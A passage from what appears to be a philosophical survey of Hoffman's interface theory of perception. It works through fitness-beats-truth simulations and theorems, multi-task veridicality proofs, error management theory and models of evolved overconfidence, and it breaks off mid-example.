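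Such agents evolved in a 2013 simulation by Mark, in which a virtual robot collects drink cans on a grid. Each square holds from 0 to 10 cans, and the points for collecting them are 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 respectively. The robot sees each square as either red or green, and its genes determine which numbers of cans look red, so there are 2,048 possible ways to assign the colours. The first generation assigned them at random and foraged very badly. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as one colour and 2 to 8 cans as the other.

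This is a good solution because, if every number of cans is equally common, squares of the first colour are worth 0.5 points on average and squares of the second are worth 6.6. A robot that saw 0 to 5 cans as red and 6 to 10 as green would learn more about the number of cans but hardly anything about the value of a square, since red squares would average 4.8 points and green squares 3.8. Hoffman and colleagues say the two colours would be worth the same, which is nearly right. The simulation shows that selection can find an order-breaking representation without anyone designing it. But as in the 2010 game, the robot has too few colours to preserve the order and also mark the best squares.

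### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Simulations cover only the cases that someone has programmed. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues sought a general result. Their theorem compares two strategies for choosing among territories or foods that an animal knows only through its senses. Both strategies receive the same stimuli and have the correct prior probabilities, the correct probability of each stimulus in each state of the world, and the correct payoffs.

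The *truth* strategy uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable state behind each stimulus (the *maximum a posteriori* estimate), looks up that state's payoff, and chooses the stimulus with the highest payoff. The *fitness-only* strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind each stimulus, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and chooses the stimulus with the highest average.

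Prakash and colleagues illustrate the difference with an animal that chooses between two stimuli, each of which could come from any of three foods:

| Food | Payoff | Prior probability | Chance of giving first stimulus | Chance of giving second stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In 28 typical encounters, the animal meets A 4 times, and B and C 12 times each. The first stimulus comes 13 times: once from A, 9 times from B and 3 times from C. The second comes 15 times: 3 times from A, 3 times from B and 9 times from C.

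The truth strategy therefore takes the first stimulus to be B, worth 4, and the second to be C, worth 3. It chooses the first. The expected payoffs are

- first stimulus: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5
- second stimulus: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3)/15 = 6.6.

An animal using the fitness-only strategy chooses the second stimulus and earns 1.6 more on average. That stimulus usually means the worst food, but there is a one in five chance it means the best food, which the truth strategy leaves out.

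Nothing can beat fitness-only on expected payoff here, because fitness-only is defined as choosing the highest expected payoff. What the theorem adds is an estimate of how often it does strictly better. If there are n possible sensory states, Prakash and colleagues say that the probability of fitness-only driving truth to extinction, taken over all possible payoff functions and priors, is at least

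(n − 3)/(n − 1).

This is 0 for three sensory states, 1/2 for five and 0.98 for 101, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The truth strategy can avoid losing only if both strategies rank the same stimulus highest, which has a probability of 2/(n − 1) according to the proof.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the basic result is circular, because it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. It also objects that the result doesn't explain how an animal could find the features that matter for fitness. The circularity objection is fair about the ranking of the two strategies, but not about the bound, which makes a further claim.

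One problem with the bound is that it treats the two favourites as unrelated, when both depend on the same payoffs and the same posterior. In a finite world where every state produced a different stimulus, the most probable state would always be the actual one, so the two strategies would make identical choices however large n was.

The bound also doesn't measure how much fitness-only wins by. Suppose there are 100 amounts of salt, an animal has 50 sensory states that each cover two neighbouring amounts, and the payoff falls by one point for each step away from a peak of 50 points. The formula gives fitness-only at least a 96% chance of strictly dominating. Yet the truth strategy's guess is never more than one step out, and it loses at most one point in expected payoff through its choice. When perception is fine and the payoff varies smoothly, fitness-only has very little to gain. The truth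 strategy does badly in the food example because the senses are poor and one unlikely food is worth five times as much as the next best.

### Credences and best guesses

The fitness-only strategy wins by using the correct posterior. In the example, after the second stimulus, it assigns the three foods the probabilities that the evidence supports, which are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth strategy calculates the same probabilities but then acts as if the food were certainly C.

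The losing strategy is therefore the less accurate one when accuracy is measured by a proper scoring rule. Suppose each animal's credences are the ones it acts on, and its Brier penalty is the sum of the squared gaps between credence and truth for the three foods. The average penalty is 0.51 for the animal that keeps its uncertainty and 0.71 for the one that is certain of its best guess. On the logarithmic score, the animal that is certain gets an infinite penalty, because it sometimes meets a food to which it gave no chance. The truth strategy does best only on the share of cases in which its single guess is right, which is 18 in 28. That measure isn't a proper score, since it gives no credit for knowing how likely the guess is to be wrong.

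So the theorem counts against point estimates, which ignore uncertainty, but not against accurate credences. An animal that has the correct posterior and maximises its expected payoff makes the same choices as the fitness-only strategy, so it can't lose to it. Schervish's result about scores and decisions would lead us to expect this.

Both strategies in the theorem receive the same stimuli through the same sensory map and differ only in what they do next, so the theorem also doesn't compare an accurate representation with a distorted one. In the 2010 simulations, by contrast, the agents did sort the world differently.

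The theorem also doesn't show that the winning animal must have accurate credences. Selection could produce an animal that simply prefers the second stimulus and has no beliefs about foods. For a single fixed choice, this animal would get the same payoff as an accurate believer, 6.6, and would have the advantage of not needing to calculate anything.

### How Hoffman's side can respond

Prakash and colleagues treat the most probable state as "truth" because vision scientists commonly model perception as a search for the scene most likely to have produced an image, and because this method gives the highest probability of picking the true scene. They acknowledge that other measures of error lead to other estimates, such as the average of the posterior. The theorem is a sound criticism of theories in which the visual system passes on only its best guess, since such a system would lose information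 that an animal could use.

They also consider the objection that an averaging strategy is implausible because people see one definite scene rather than a blend of possible ones. They answer that a definite experience is no evidence that the visual system estimates the true state of the world. They think the brain does make probabilistic inferences, but within a set of representations that selection has shaped and that may have no structure in common with the world.

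This suggests how they would answer the point about credences. The correct posterior in their model is over states of the objective world. They include it only so that the two strategies can compete on equal terms, and they do not believe that any animal has one. The abstract of the published article, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), states the result conditionally: if one starts by assuming that perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that does not try to estimate the true state does better. On this reading, the theorem is an argument against their opponents that starts from the opponents' own assumption.

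The theorem alone is not enough for the reply to succeed. Given the assumption, the theorem implies that an animal should infer how probable each state of the world is and then use all of those probabilities. Someone who believes that perception is accurate can accept this. To show that our categories don't match the world at all, Hoffman's side needs a different argument, and they have offered one.

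### Do payoffs preserve the structure of the world?

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* examines payoff functions instead of strategies. A payoff function assigns a value to each state of the world. Prakash and his co-authors ask how many of the possible functions preserve a given structure, starting with order. A payoff function preserves the order of amounts if more of a resource is always at least as good, or always at least as bad, but not if a middle amount is best. They argue that when payoffs don't preserve the order, selection will favour perceptions that don't preserve it either.

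The paper counts payoff functions to find the probability that one preserves order. With 10 amounts of a resource and 10 possible payoffs, about 6.5 billion functions reach the highest payoff at least once. (The paper leaves out the others because an animal could never do well under them.) Of those 6.5 billion, only about one in 67,000 never changes direction. The share approaches zero as the number of amounts and payoffs increases.

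Three more theorems give the same limit for permutation groups, which describe symmetry and the rearrangement of objects; cyclic groups, which describe rotations; and measurable spaces, which describe events that can have probabilities. Prakash and his co-authors conclude that the probability of perceiving any of these structures accurately is zero.

This conclusion depends on treating all payoff functions as equally likely. The paper defends this as the standard unbiased way to count and says that anyone who prefers another must explain why natural selection requires it. But real payoffs depend on chemistry and physics, so neighbouring amounts usually have similar effects. Most of the functions counted are jagged: one more sip of water might save an animal, the next might kill it, and the one after that might save it again.

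The paper's own biological examples are improbable by this count. Too little or too much oxygen harms people, and so does too little or too much blood glucose. Payoffs like these rise to a single peak or plateau and then fall. With 10 amounts and 10 payoffs, only about one function in 1,400 has that shape or a simpler one. If payoff functions were drawn at random, the need for a moderate amount of something would be very rare, yet Hoffman and his colleagues rightly say that such needs are everywhere. Their examples are good evidence that payoffs often do not preserve the order of amounts, and the counting adds nothing to that evidence.

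A second difficulty is that payoffs can break the order of amounts even if an animal's perceptions preserve it. An animal can perceive amounts in order and still choose the middle, like the simulated agent of Schaffner and colleagues. The critical realist in the 2010 simulations did this too, but it lost because it had only three colours to cover the whole scale. The theorems about payoff functions do not deal with how many categories an animal has.

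It is hard even to see why payoffs should share the structure of rotations. Directions form a circle, so an animal that keeps turning ends up facing the way it started. Payoffs would have this structure only if the highest value were followed by the lowest. An animal may still benefit from knowing which direction a predator is coming from and how far to turn to face away from it.

The result about probabilities is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. According to the paper, most payoff functions are not measurable, so the probabilities of events in our experience carry no information about the probabilities of events in the world. But Hoffman and colleagues define an interface strategy as one that relates these probabilities systematically, and the fitness-only strategy needs such a relation to calculate expected payoffs. If an animal's stimuli carried no information about probabilities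 in the world, it would have no way to prefer one stimulus to another.

Critics have also suggested that payoff functions may come close to preserving the world's structure, which would let selection produce nearly accurate perceptions. The paper replies that such functions would also be close to countless structures that the world doesn't have, so selection would push perceptions equally towards those. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the critics, because a map that is nearly right about a coastline is still useful when it also resembles coastlines that don't exist.

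*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a study of bees and bats, contradicts Hoffman's view of vision. It distinguishes problems that an animal can solve with shortcuts from problems that require an accurate internal model, and places visual perception in the second group. It concludes, "Here, fitness needs truth". Deciding between these views requires examining the range of tasks an animal faces, which neither the theorem nor the counting argument covers.

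### Does the theory undermine its own evidence?

Hoffman draws his conclusion from evolutionary biology, but biologists learned about evolution from fossils, animals and laboratory instruments, all of which are physical objects in space and time. If physical objects are only icons, he seems to have undermined the evidence for his own premise. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) shows how far the problem extends by applying the theory to science itself. It describes space, time, physical objects and causality as a species-specific adaptation rather than an insight, although science is based on observations made in these terms.

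*Fusions of Consciousness* raises a version of the same difficulty. It interprets modern physics as showing that space-time is not fundamental, and asks how this can be consistent with a theory about organisms that evolve in time and look for resources in space.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that evolution has an abstract core of variation, selection and retention. Anything that copies itself with variations, some of which last better than others, will evolve in this sense. Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett popularised the idea as Universal Darwinism, and some writers have applied it to music, languages and institutions. Since the core does not involve DNA, organisms or space, someone can use it without assuming that our perceptions of those things are accurate.

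This defends the mathematics, because a theorem about competing strategies holds whatever the world is made of. But the theorem doesn't show that human perception is the product of variation, selection and retention. The evidence for that comes from bones, genes and living animals. The claim that payoffs usually peak in the middle also rests on facts about oxygen, salt and glucose. Hoffman could say that we should take this evidence seriously but not literally, as with the rattlesnake. He would then have to explain how icons that hide the structure of the world can still support a conclusion about how our perceptions relate to that structure.

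Hoffman has a safer way to use the argument. Many vision scientists believe that our perceptions are accurate *because* evolution made them so. Hoffman can accept their biology for the sake of argument and try to show that it leads to the opposite conclusion. If he succeeds, he will have shown that their beliefs contradict each other, without having to defend the biology himself. (Alvin Plantinga has used a similar strategy against the view that nature is all there is.) But a contradiction does not show which belief is false, so the argument would remove one reason for trusting our perceptions without establishing that space, time and objects are icons.

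## Why many tasks push representations towards accuracy

The agents in Hoffman's simulations each collect one resource with one payoff function, and the fitness-beats-truth theorem also compares strategies for a single kind of choice. Real animals use the same senses to find food, avoid predators and choose mates. A way of grouping world states that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, give the example of a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and eats fly larvae, the best of which live in fresh water. If the frog perceives only whether a pool is good or bad for eggs, fresh and very salty pools seem the same to it, so it can't tell where to feed. If it perceives only whether a pool is fresh, it can feed, but it can't tell which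 of the other pools will kill its eggs. To do both well, it has to tell low, medium and high salt apart.

In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether a representation that serves more purposes should become more accurate. They saw "no principled reason" why it should, but left the question open until someone had developed detailed mathematical models.

### Knowing which way to move

Meeting even one need can require more than a signal of good or bad. *Between Interface and Truth*, a March 2026 preprint by Dalla Riva, credits this argument to the vision scientist Barton Anderson, who replied to Hoffman in 2015. Anderson objected that the animals in Hoffman's games adapt only through natural selection, over many generations. A living animal also corrects imbalances during its life, which requires knowing whether it has too much or too little of something.

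Suppose that low, medium and high salt levels are equally common, and an animal can swim towards the sea for saltier water, swim upriver for fresher water, or stay where it is. If it perceives only "good" and "bad", it knows when to stay but has to guess which way to swim from bad water, so it acts correctly two-thirds of the time. An animal that perceives all three levels always acts correctly.

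With only two categories, however, preserving the order of salt levels is no better than breaking it. An animal that separates low salt from everything else always knows when to swim towards the sea, but in other water it can't tell whether to stay or swim upriver, so it also acts correctly two times in three. Anderson's argument therefore supports making more distinctions, which requires a third category.

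### Combining signals

Some signals are useful only in combination. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) discusses the worry that signals shaped by usefulness will carry much more information about usefulness than about the world, and presents a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's version of it.

The four-state world provides a simple example of combining signals. Suppose an agent's payoff depends on whether the two bits differ, and the agent has a separate sense for each bit. Neither sense alone can predict the payoff, because knowing one bit leaves the chance that the bits differ at one half. Each sense helps only if it tracks its own bit accurately, so that the agent can compare the two. Selection for payoff alone would then produce two senses that each track a fact with no value on its own. Similarly, a squirrel might judge whether a nut is full by comparing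 its weight with its size, since neither would be enough alone.

This reason for accuracy disappears when one cue predicts the payoff well. The tick, for example, has nothing to combine with its one cue.

### Changing environments

Accurate perception can also remain useful when payoffs change. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which sparrows prefer large worms. Small worms are therefore more likely to survive, so a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and the same number of worms then provides less food. A sparrow that perceives only whether a place has "enough" worms by the old standard will settle for too few, while one that perceives the number and size of the worms can move somewhere better.

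The example assumes that the first sparrow can't learn a new standard by going hungry. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) say the sparrow's visual system would presumably take generations to retune.

Their 2021 paper includes two mathematical models. In the first, two features of the environment, x and y, rise and fall at different rates. The true payoff is

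U = x + y − xy/I,

where I is a constant, and a larger I means that the features interact less. The interface agent has a fixed estimate of the payoff, which is exactly right at the start. The realist agent perceives both features and adds them up, ignoring their interaction. Suppose I is 10 and both features start at 1. The true payoff is 1.9, so the interface agent makes no error and the realist, who estimates 2, is wrong by 0.1. When both features have fallen to 0.5, the true payoff is 0.975. The interface agent is now wrong by 0.925 and the realist by only 0.025.

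So the realist does better once the environment has drifted far enough from its starting point. But the interface agent loses because its estimate never changes, whereas Hoffman's interface agents do respond to their surroundings. An agent whose perception tracked the payoff would beat the realist. The sparrows are a better argument against Hoffman, because in their case the relation between the number of worms and the payoff changes.

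The second model concerns how much it is worth knowing. The environment has N relevant yes-or-no features, and the members of a population know K of them. In each generation, f harmful changes occur, each doing average damage w to a population that knows nothing. Knowledge reduces this damage, but gathering it also lowers fitness, and more steeply as K approaches N. The total loss of fitness per generation is

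f × w × (1 − K/N) + Kc/(N − K),

where c sets the price of information. The population lasts longest when K = N(1 − √(c/(fw))). Suppose there are 100 features and c equals w. With one harmful change per generation, the population does best by knowing nothing. With four it should know 50 features, and with 25 it should know 80.

This gives animals a reason to collect facts that have no immediate use. It doesn't show that an accurate representation beats a distorted one, because the populations in the model differ only in how much they know, and everything they know is true.

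### Evolution with many goals

Berke and colleagues compared accurate and distorted representations by adapting Mark's 2013 simulation, in which selection produced order-breaking perceptions. An agent's genes determine, for life, whether it sees each of 11 amounts of a resource as red or green. In each round, the agent chooses among 2 to 11 different amounts and knows which payoff function applies. It works out whether red or green amounts are worth more on average under that function, then takes an amount of the better colour.

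Each generation has 1,000 agents and lasts 100 rounds. Agents with higher total payoffs tend to leave more offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's colours, but each of the 11 colours has a one in 1,000 chance of switching. The payoff functions are smooth curves, and Berke and colleagues discarded any that only rose or only fell, because those would favour order-preserving perception from the start. They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each.

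They count a colouring as veridical if it preserves order, with all the red amounts on one side of a boundary and all the green amounts on the other. Only about one in a hundred possible colourings does this. The share of simulations in which the most common colouring at the end was veridical rose with the number of payoff functions:

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations ending with a veridical colouring |
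|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents in the final generations split the scale almost evenly, with five amounts in one colour and six in the other. Another 11% differed from this pattern only in the colour of one amount at one end. The 8% with one function were mostly accidents that occurred when the best amounts happened to lie near one end of the scale, so a colouring that separated good from bad also preserved the order.

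Berke and colleagues drew these payoff functions at random, so many of them were similar, and the numbers may overstate how many goals an animal needs before accuracy helps it. In a second set of simulations, two goals were enough if they were sufficiently different. These simulations used only two payoff functions and varied how much the curves overlapped. When the overlap was above 99%, 90% of simulations ended with an order-breaking colouring. When it was about 50%, 91% ended with a veridical one, and when it was about 10%, all of them did.

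The results depend on payoffs being smooth. If neighbouring amounts usually have similar payoffs, an agent with two colours loses least by giving neighbours the same colour. Berke and colleagues accept that no colouring would have an advantage if payoffs jumped up and down along the scale. Smoothness is a much more reasonable assumption than the one in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, which counts every payoff function, however jagged, as equally likely. The agents are also unrealistic because they calculate without error which colour is better for each of up to 2,000 purposes, while a real animal would have to inherit or learn this.

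### The distance between two states

Berke and colleagues offered simulations but no proof. Dalla Riva provides a proof for an agent that uses one *encoding*, a fixed sorting of world states into groups, for every task. When its task changes, the agent can respond differently to a perception, but the same world state still produces the same perception.

A task assigns a number to each state of the world, such as the payoff the state offers for some purpose. The *task distribution* is the set of tasks an agent faces, each weighted by how often it occurs and how much it matters. The agent estimates each task's payoff from what it perceives, and its loss is the square of its error. Its best estimate is the average payoff of the states in the group it perceives, weighted by their probabilities. The *risk* R of an encoding is the average loss of this estimate over all states and tasks.

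Dalla Riva then defines a distance between two states, s and t, as their mean squared payoff difference across the task distribution:

D(s, t) = average over tasks f of (f(s) − f(t))².

If two states offer the same payoff on every task, the distance between them is zero. If they differ greatly on important tasks, the distance is large. The risk depends only on which states an encoding merges. Each pair of states s and t in the same group G adds

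P(s) × P(t) × D(s, t) / P(G)

to the risk, where P(G) is the total probability of the group. The formula works because the average squared error around a mean can be calculated from the squared differences between pairs of values.

Every term is zero or positive, which gives the theorem that an encoding has zero risk exactly when it merges only states at distance zero from each other. Dalla Riva calls this property *ecological veridicality*, because the encoding preserves the distinctions that the agent's tasks require. An encoding that makes additional distinctions also has zero risk, if the agent has room for them. But if every pair of states differs on some task that has weight, only an encoding that separates all the states has zero risk.

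### One task and two tasks

In the four-state world, each state has a probability of 1/4. Let the first task have a payoff equal to the first bit, and the second a payoff equal to the second bit. If both tasks have equal weight, two states that differ in one bit are at distance 1/2, and two that differ in both bits are at distance 1. The formula gives these risks:

| Groups | Risk with the first task only | Risk with both tasks |
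|---|---|---|
| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 0 | 1/8 |
| {00, 10}, {01}, {11} | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| {00, 01}, {10}, {11} | 0 | 1/16 |
| Every state separate | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the one-bit encoding. With both tasks, each of its two groups merges two states at distance 1/2 and adds (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/16, so the total is 1/8. Calculating the error directly gives the same result. The agent makes no error about the first bit. It knows nothing about the second, so it estimates 1/2 and always has a squared error of 1/4. The average over the two tasks is 1/8.

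The encoding in the second row has lower risk than the one-bit encoding whenever the second task has more than a third of the total weight. Only an encoding that separates every state has zero risk whenever both tasks have nonzero weight.

Tuning perception to the average of the two payoffs, as a defender of Hoffman might suggest, would give the agent three groups but let it do no better than it could with two. The average payoff is 0 in state 00, 1/2 in both 01 and 10, and 1 in 11, so this encoding would merge 01 with 10. Those two states are at distance 1, and merging them gives a risk of 1/8. Berke and colleagues explain that such averaging fails because an animal needs to know what something is worth for its present purpose, which the average over all purposes doesn't provide.

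An agent that serves several tasks can gain knowledge that no single task requires. Suppose an agent has to estimate the first bit of a two-bit state and whether the two bits differ. Neither task is to estimate the second bit, but any two of the four states have different answers on at least one task, so a zero-risk encoding has to separate all four. An agent with this encoding could also name the second bit.

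This makes the accuracy view and the success view agree more often about versatile agents than about specialists. An agent with one fixed representation will struggle to succeed across Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments if that representation merges states that matter. Dalla Riva's risk formula applies to any such agent, whether it evolved or was trained, and a parallel theorem covers AI agents.

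### How close selection gets

Dalla Riva proves that in a very large population whose fitness falls in proportion to risk, selection reduces the average risk in each generation, although mutation can undo some of the improvement. Over time, the population concentrates around the lowest-risk encodings that mutation can reach from its starting point. Evolution may not reach the encoding with the lowest possible risk, because an animal's development can rule out some of the intermediate steps towards it.

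Small payoff differences are another obstacle to accurate representations. Dalla Riva simulated populations of 500 agents with 11 world states and 11 possible perceptions, using six families of tasks. In the family where every pair of states differed substantially in payoff, about 63% of agents ended up with a different perception for each state. A random encoding would achieve this about once in 7,000 tries. The share was about 17% in the next best family and close to zero in the other four.

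Average risk was low in every family and, if anything, highest in the one where most agents separated every state. In the others, some states had such similar payoffs that merging them did almost no harm, so selection was too weak to remove the mergers that mutation kept producing. A population can therefore perform very well even if its agents don't distinguish every state of their world.

### Switching between representations

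The argument from many tasks requires an animal to use the same representation for every task. If the frog could perceive pools one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry, it could use a separate fitness-tuned representation for each task. Dalla Riva accepts that if the frog could switch between them instantly and without any penalty, Hoffman's result for single tasks would apply to each one.

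Berke and colleagues answer that perception is largely *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that goals and beliefs do not change how things look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. A stick also looks the same whether a person wants it for firewood or as a weapon.

Psychologists disagree about how far this is true. In one well-known experiment, wearing a heavy backpack appeared to make hills look steeper, but the effect disappeared when later experimenters gave people a different explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues think many similar findings have explanations of this kind, but they make their own argument conditional on perception being impenetrable. In the Zurich experiment, perception changed with training, and only in precision, so the result doesn't show that people can switch to a new representation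 whenever their goals change.

If an agent switches what it perceives to suit each task, the argument from many tasks applies to its senses instead of to what it perceives at any moment. Suppose an agent in the four-state world perceives only the first bit when it needs the first bit, and only the second when it needs the second. Its sense organs must still detect both bits, because no later stage can recover a distinction that the senses have lost. The exception is an animal that can redirect the sense organ itself, for example by turning its head.

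### Too little capacity

An animal may have too few categories to make all the distinctions its tasks require. The theorem then shows which mergers do the least harm, and these do not always preserve order.

Suppose the frog can sort pools into only two groups, and low, medium and high salt are equally common. A medium-salt pool is worth 1 for egg-laying, a low-salt pool is worth 1 for feeding, and every other payoff is 0. Feeding has weight w and egg-laying has weight 1 − w. If the frog merges low with high salt, which breaks the order, its risk is w/6. If it merges medium with high salt, which preserves the order, its risk is (1 − w)/6. The order-breaking grouping is therefore better if egg-laying has more weight, and the order-preserving one is better if feeding does. With a third group, the frog could reduce its risk to zero whatever the weights.

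Adding a second task therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate representation when capacity is short. In Berke and colleagues' simulations, agents with only two colours usually preserved order because their goals covered the whole scale fairly evenly. Dalla Riva takes the number of categories as given, though how many an animal should have would depend on the energy needed to maintain them.

### Distinctions without order

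An agent can also make every distinction it needs without perceiving the order of the world. Suppose the frog has two separate perceptions, "good for eggs" and "good for feeding". A fresh pool is good only for feeding, a medium pool is good only for eggs and a very salty pool is good for neither. The frog can tell all three apart and has zero risk, but it doesn't perceive saltiness. Berke and colleagues recognise that if an animal can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension could specialise in one task, and the result would be an interface.

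The theorem allows this because it concerns only which states an encoding separates. Dalla Riva treats the names of the perceptions as arbitrary, so shuffling them would not change an encoding's risk. Earlier uses of "veridical" had the stronger requirement that perceptions preserve structure such as order. Hoffman could accept the theorem and still call the frog's perceptions icons.

The frog's icons still hide less than Hoffman's theory requires. If a new purpose arises for which very salty pools are best, the frog can already recognise them. But it can't guess the value of one salt level from the values of nearby levels. An animal that perceives salt levels in order could learn that medium pools are better than fresh ones for a new purpose, and try saltier ones next. As more purposes arise, a separate label for each also takes up more room than one scale of saltiness that serves them all.

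Selection does not preserve distinctions that make no difference to any task, because an encoding can merge the states they separate without increasing its risk. A tick that feeds equally well on deer and dogs has no need to tell them apart. Dalla Riva connects this with Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the perceptual world specific to each species, and treats accuracy as always relative to the tasks a lineage has faced. Those tasks can change, partly because animals alter their surroundings, so a species may lose a useless distinction that later becomes important.

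The theorem also doesn't specify what the states of the world are. A zero-risk encoding distinguishes any two states that matter differently to an animal, whether those states are amounts of salt in space and time or something humans have never conceived of. The theorem therefore can't refute Hoffman's claim that physical objects are only icons. Anderson suggested a more modest test of accuracy, which compares perception with other methods of measurement instead of with a world that nobody can observe directly. A frog would pass this test for salt if it told apart the same pools as a salinity meter.

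## False beliefs that pay

Hoffman's theory is about how perception sorts the world, but most writers on useful falsehoods discuss beliefs, such as "that is a snake" or "I can win this fight". Given Schervish's theorem, a false belief can reliably benefit an agent only if the agent uses its credences poorly, or if holding the belief changes what happens or is rewarding in itself.

### Snakes and sticks

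Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, develop *error management theory*. According to this theory, if one kind of mistake has harmed animals more than the opposite mistake over evolutionary history, selection will have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. Engineers design smoke alarms on the same principle. They accept some false alarms from burnt toast, which are a nuisance, because missing a fire can be fatal.

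Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy when it steps aside for a stick, 50 when it mistakes a snake for a stick, and none when it responds correctly. Out of 1,000 faint shapes in the grass, 30 are snakes. An animal that ignores every shape loses 30 × 50 = 1,500 units. One that always steps aside loses only 970, although it reacts wrongly 97% of the time. If p is the animal's credence that a shape is a snake, stepping aside is better when 50p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51 (about 2%).

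In Haselton and Nettle's example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, an animal should step aside even when a stick would be over five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. The balance of harms can also favour scepticism. A woman judging whether a man will stay to help raise a child should want strong evidence that he will if desertion would harm her much more than turning down a faithful partner.

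### Cautious action without false belief

The animal can do this without a false belief, as long as its threshold for action is low. If it accurately assigns a probability of 0.03 to there being a snake, it will still step aside, because 0.03 is above the threshold of 1/51.

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. By that definition, an animal that steps aside to avoid a possible snake has adopted the belief that a snake is there, however unlikely it thinks that is. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that this confuses biased behaviour with biased belief. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, by Efferson, McKay and Fehr, illustrates the difference with a bet that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses $1. Someone who knows the odds exactly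 should take the bet, even though he has a 99% chance of losing his dollar.

A false credence may lead to the right action in one decision and the wrong action in the next. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 90% chance that a shape is a snake, when the evidence supports only 3%. She steps aside, as she should. Then she meets a similar shape on a narrow path, where she can avoid it only by a detour that loses her 10 units of utility. Walking on would lose her 50 units if the shape is a snake, so her expected loss is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units, and she should walk on. But she thinks her expected loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45 units, so she takes the detour and loses 8.5 units more than she would on average by walking on.

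A biased belief can also make a cautious animal too cautious. If an animal already has the right threshold of 1/51 but overstates the odds of a snake tenfold, it will step aside for shapes that have only a 0.2% chance of being snakes. It then spends about 1 unit of energy each time to avoid an average loss of 0.1 units.

Cautious behaviour is therefore poor evidence of distorted belief. People may avoid a mistake because they think it likely or because they think it would be very harmful, and McKay and Efferson show that countless combinations of beliefs could produce the same behaviour. Even a careful experiment may not reveal which beliefs people hold. Wilke and Barrett paid people to predict hits and misses in a sequence as random as coin tosses, with the same reward for every correct guess. The participants tended to guess as if they expected streaks. But every way of guessing earns the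 same on average on such a sequence, so someone who knew it was random would have had no reason to avoid betting on streaks.

Hearing provides better evidence of biased judgement. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, Neuhoff found that listeners judged sounds of rising intensity to be closer than sounds of falling intensity at the same distance. Haselton and Nettle explain this by arguing that it is better to prepare for an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to judge the arrival time accurately and prepare early.

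### When a biased belief is cheaper

A biased belief can help an animal if something prevents it from forming accurate credences or acting on them sensibly. For example, a simple animal might flee only when its credence in danger is above 1/2, a rule that selection can't easily change. With accurate credences, the animal would ignore a 3% chance of a snake. It would do better if selection inflated its credence enough to make it flee, because the false belief would compensate for the crude rule.

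*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) suggests several reasons why such a bias might evolve instead of a lower threshold. The bias might use less energy, produce faster reactions or be easier to build from existing brain machinery. A population might also be stuck with it because the first steps towards a better system would reduce fitness. McKay and Efferson agree that the theory needs some such constraint, but note that constraints are harder to explain if the mind is made up of specialised modules, as many evolutionary psychologists think. If the modules work independently, selection should be able to improve one without harming the others.

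Efferson and colleagues tested both explanations in an experiment. When one mistake had worse consequences than the other, participants changed their choices to avoid it. A prime meant to trigger a supposed bias towards detecting hidden agents had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against such a bias, because the prime may have failed to trigger it.

Their model suggests that evidence can limit the effects of a moderate bias. Suppose people think their eyes are right 90% of the time, but they mistake a stick for a snake one time in five. If the object is a stick, each new look will on average lower their credence that it is a snake when that credence is above 1/8, and raise it when it is below. The bias stops them from settling on the truth, but does not make them increasingly sure that the stick is a snake.

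### Overconfidence

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) contains the best-known model in which a false belief beats an accurate one. Two individuals find a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger, but it overestimates or underestimates the other's strength by a fixed amount, with equal probability.

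Overconfident individuals overestimate their own strength. When r is more than 1.5 times c, the population evolves until everyone's overconfidence is as large as their misjudgement of others. When r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population is also stable if misjudgements are small enough. When r is less than a third of c, a population of underconfident individuals is stable.

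Johnson and Fowler also modelled normally distributed misjudgements. Overconfidence wins when r is more than about 0.7 times c, and underconfidence wins below that. An unbiased population is stable only exactly at that threshold. If individuals could judge each other perfectly, the weaker one would always give way and there would be no fights.

A single encounter shows where the figure of 1.5 comes from. Suppose everyone in the population is overconfident, and one individual gets the impression that it is slightly weaker than its rival. There are four equally likely cases:

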